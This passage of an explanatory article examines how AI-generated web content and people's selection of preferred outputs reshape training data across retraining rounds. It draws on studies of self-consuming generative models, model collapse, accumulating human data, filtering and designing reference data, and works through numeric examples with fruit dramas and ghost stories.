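Graphite's figure has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025. The firm suspects that publishers held back because articles written mainly by AI do badly in search, and says a separate study found that such articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. If publishers did hold back for that reason, ranking systems already affect what a crawler can collect.

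Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI pages were more alike than other pages, with an average semantic similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053. That is a third higher, but both scores are close to zero because two random webpages seldom share a subject. Pages were also more alike overall in months with more AI text. However, AI text kept increasing during the only 33 months studied, so anything else that changed over that period could have produced the pattern. The researchers found no significant loss of variety in writing style, although 83 percent of the Americans they surveyed thought individual styles were disappearing.

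### Selection before training

People throw away much of what AI makes for them and post the versions they prefer. Other people then like or share some of those. This selection can change a training set even when the number of AI works in it stays the same.

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user can ask for a larger version of a favourite. The dataset JourneyDB contains pictures that users enlarged in this way (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*). Another collection, LAION-Aesthetics, includes AI images selected by software trained on people's ratings. According to the documentation for those ratings, the raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich backgrounds, so the software may have learned a rather narrow taste.

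These datasets show that users' choices have entered public training data, but not how much views and likes influence the data used to train today's leading models. Someone who enlarges one of four generated pictures is choosing among versions of her own idea, whereas a like on TikTok also depends on which videos the ranking system displayed.

Engagement could affect training data even if no developer looked at engagement figures. If a hit leads creators to make 1,000 imitations, a crawler that collects pages at random will find more works in that format. A developer who removed exact duplicates would still keep most of the imitations, because a blueberry drama isn't an exact duplicate of a strawberry drama.

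### Retraining on what people choose

Ferbach and colleagues studied what happens when people keep choosing a model's best outputs and developers train the next model on those. The model offers several candidates, and a user picks one. A work with an appeal of 2 is twice as likely to be picked as one with an appeal of 1. (In the paper, appeal is *e* raised to the power of a "reward" score.) If there are very many candidates, the outputs follow the replicator rule with appeal in place of payoff, so each work's new share is its old share times its appeal, divided by the average appeal.

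If work *i* has share *pᵢ* and appeal *aᵢ*, and the average appeal is *A*, the new average is

$$\sum_i p_i\frac{a_i}{A}\,a_i=A+\frac{\text{variance of appeal}}{A}$$

The variance measures how much appeal differs from work to work. It can't be negative, so the average rises in every round until all the remaining works are equally appealing. Ferbach and colleagues proved that this happens with two or more candidates. The average can't rise above the appeal of the best work, so the increases, and therefore the variance, must eventually shrink to zero.

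Suppose a model makes equal numbers of fruit dramas and ghost stories, and people prefer fruit dramas 2 to 1. In the table, the first model family trains only on selected outputs. The second gets half its training data from a fixed reference set split equally between the two formats.

| Retraining rounds | Fruit dramas, selected outputs only | Average appeal, selected outputs only | Fruit dramas, half reference data |
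|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 1.67 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.80 | 62% |
| 3 | 89% | 1.89 | 63% |
| Eventually | 100% | 2.00 | 64% |

Ghost stories disappear from the first family even though a third of people would choose one over a fruit drama. In the second, the share of fruit dramas, *p*, stops changing when

$$p=\frac12\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The solution is about 0.64. The reference data keep supplying ghost stories, but selection still leaves them with less than half of the output.

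Fewer candidates slow the process. After one round without reference data, fruit dramas would make up 58 percent of outputs if users chose between two candidates, and 63 percent if they chose among four, as on Midjourney. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that a model stays within a fixed distance of its reference data if selected outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training set, where *K* is the number of candidates, so less than a quarter for four candidates. The half-and-half example falls outside this guarantee but still stabilizes.

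Selection preserves some variety. Works that tie for the greatest appeal survive in their original proportions, so if people liked strawberry and blueberry dramas equally, the model would keep making both. If people prefer a false news story to a correct one, the same process favours the false one.

The researchers tested this with a model that makes small pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In each round, the model produced 50,000 pictures, and software standing in for human users selected 2,500 for retraining. When the software favoured aeroplanes, the model ended up making almost nothing else. In another test, the software favoured pictures it could classify with confidence, whatever they showed. The mix still became increasingly uneven, because some kinds were easier to classify than others. When two-thirds of the training data were real pictures, the mix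 stayed roughly even, and the quality the software selected for still improved for a time.

### When people disagree about what is best

The theorem assumes that everyone's choices follow the same fixed preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds people who choose differently, such as workers whom a rival company hires to pick bad outputs. The outputs' average appeal to ordinary users still rises if the two groups' tastes are positively correlated, but it can fall if their tastes are opposed, and adding real data may not prevent this.

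Their formula can also describe an honest audience with mixed tastes. Suppose some people prefer ghost stories 2 to 1, and everyone else prefers fruit dramas 2 to 1. If a fraction *f* of all choices come from the ghost-story fans, and there are again very many candidates, the share of fruit dramas settles at

$$2-3f$$

as long as *f* is between one-third and two-thirds. With 40 percent ghost-story fans, fruit dramas level off at 80 percent, even without reference data. With 30 percent, they take over completely. A sizeable minority can therefore keep a format alive, while a smaller one loses it altogether. A platform that separates the two audiences' choices could preserve both formats more easily, but a developer who pools all the choices loses that information.

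### When tastes follow the model

What people see may also change their preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines selection with this kind of drift. In its model, people's tastes move part of the way towards the average output of the new generator after each retraining round.

With fixed tastes, fruit dramas win because people prefer them, wherever they start. With drifting tastes, an early lead can create the preference. Suppose people begin with no preference between fruit dramas and ghost stories. Let *d* be their preference, from −1 if they want only ghost stories to 1 if they want only fruit dramas, and suppose that

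$$\text{new odds of a fruit drama}=\text{old odds}\times e^{2d}$$

After each round, *d* moves halfway towards the difference between the two formats' shares. If fruit dramas start at 55 percent of outputs, that difference is 0.10, so people soon prefer them slightly. Fruit dramas reach 70 percent after four rounds and 97 percent after seven. If they start at 45 percent instead, ghost stories take over at the same speed, even though the formats themselves are the same in both cases.

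Enough reference data can prevent this lock-in. Suppose the reference set in the example is split evenly between the two formats. If it makes up more than half of the training data, the model returns to an even mix whichever format led at first. If it makes up only 40 percent, the early leader keeps about 71 percent of outputs.

Wei and colleagues proved that a single stable outcome exists when reference data make up a large enough part of the mix. Their proof always requires more than five-sixths reference data, and far more when preferences strongly affect choices. At the settings of their main experiment, it applies only if no more than about one training example in ten billion is a selected output. The experiment used one in ten and the model remained stable, so much less reference data can suffice than the proof requires.

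One experiment used a model that generated ten kinds of picture. When simulated users began by preferring aeroplanes and the model trained only on the pictures they chose, aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent of outputs to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. When users began by preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90 percent of the training data was real pictures, the outputs stayed close to an even mix whichever preference users started with.

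This is better evidence for the effect of selection than for the effect of drifting tastes. Preferences moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model's output in each round, so most of the original preference for aeroplanes or cats remained at the end. The users were also simulated. To test drift, researchers would need to show people the outputs of successive models and measure how much their preferences moved.

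### Model collapse without selection

Model collapse is a loss of variety and accuracy in a model trained repeatedly on earlier models' outputs. It can happen even if nobody selects among those outputs. Ferbach and colleagues credit teams led by Sina Alemohammad and Ilia Shumailov with first showing that outputs deteriorate badly when models train only on synthetic data.

When models train on the output of earlier models, rare kinds of work can disappear from the training data because a limited sample can miss them. Suppose a model learns from 100 works, one of which is a musical. If it makes 100 new works, each with a 1 percent chance of being a musical, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them will be. In that case, a model trained only on the new works has no musical to learn from. Models also make mistakes, and those mistakes enter the next training set.

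Sampling and selection remove variety in different ways. In the example with fruit dramas and ghost stories, sampling alone favours neither format. Their shares would change at random each round until one format disappeared. Larger samples would slow this loss, but selection would eliminate ghost stories regardless of sample size.

Selection can also reduce the variety of formats much faster than random sampling alone. At the start, two works picked at random have a 50 percent chance of being in different formats. Three rounds of selection reduce that chance to 20 percent. With samples of 100 works and no selection, the same drop would take about 92 rounds on average.

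Users who can choose among outputs would reject the obvious nonsense that a collapsing model can produce. Their selection can therefore keep quality high while variety falls, and a developer who checks only whether people like the outputs may not notice the decline.

### Keeping human data

One reply to warnings about collapse is that developers can keep old data. Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved that a model can remain stable if enough of its training data are real, but their proof covered only cases where less than a third of the data were synthetic. Ferbach and colleagues extended the proof to larger synthetic shares, provided that the best available model is close enough to the real data. Wei and Zhang also cite work by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues on adding each generation of outputs to all the earlier data instead of replacing the earlier data.

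Accumulation helps less when people select the outputs. Suppose developers start with a batch of human works, half of them fruit dramas, and add an equally large batch of selected outputs in every round. If people prefer fruit dramas 2 to 1, fruit dramas make up 67 percent of the data after three rounds and 78 percent after ten. If each new batch replaced the old data, those shares would be 89 and 99.9 percent. Accumulation slows the loss of other formats, such as ghost stories, but their share keeps falling because the original human works become a shrinking part of the data. To stop the decline, developers would have to keep adding human data or give the old data more weight.

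### Filtering

Developers can also try to remove AI text. If a third of English pages contain it, a filter with the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured would reduce that share to about 12 percent, but would also wrongly remove 4.5 percent of the human pages. In other languages, it might miss nearly two-thirds of the AI text. Dolezal and colleagues suggest verifying human authorship when a work is made, because detection may become less reliable and already fails on very short texts.

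A quality filter can remove the errors that build up in model collapse, whoever wrote them, but it can also change the mix of work that remains. In the picture experiment, a preference for images that software could easily classify made the mix of subjects less even, although nobody had intended to favour any of them. A developer who filters for quality therefore also needs to check what kinds of work the filter removes.

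### Making data on purpose

Developers can generate synthetic data for a particular purpose and check it before training, instead of relying on whatever people happen to post. Ferbach and colleagues cite studies in which selected synthetic data improved image classifiers and even generative models. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to matter mainly in pretraining, because developers mostly use newly made data for later stages.

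Deliberately chosen reference data can also counteract people's preferences. When half the training data was reference data split evenly between the two formats, fruit dramas settled at 64 percent. If two-thirds of the reference data were ghost stories, the model would settle at an even split. Developers could collect those stories from people or generate them. But current models already write stories that resemble one another, so 1,000 generated ghost stories might restore the format's share while adding only a few plots.

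Wei and colleagues tested a method for choosing the cheapest suitable reference data. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 percent of a model's pictures, and assumed that examples of these four were expensive. An even mix of all ten kinds of picture missed the target for all four when it made up half of the training data. A mix designed to meet the target did so when it made up only a third. The designed mix cost about 7 percent more than the even mix that failed, but a third less than an even mix that met the target by making up 80 percent of the data.

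The developer has to decide in advance which kinds of work to protect. This is easy with ten labelled categories, but much harder with all the stories people might want to tell. For example, a developer who counts stories by genre may protect horror stories without noticing that they now all have the same ending.

Data made by people can lose variety too. In the half-and-half example, the reference set always contained equal numbers of fruit dramas and ghost stories. If human creators joined the craze and 80 percent of new reference works were fruit dramas, their share of the model's outputs would settle at 86 percent instead of 64, even if a perfect filter removed every AI-generated work from the reference set.
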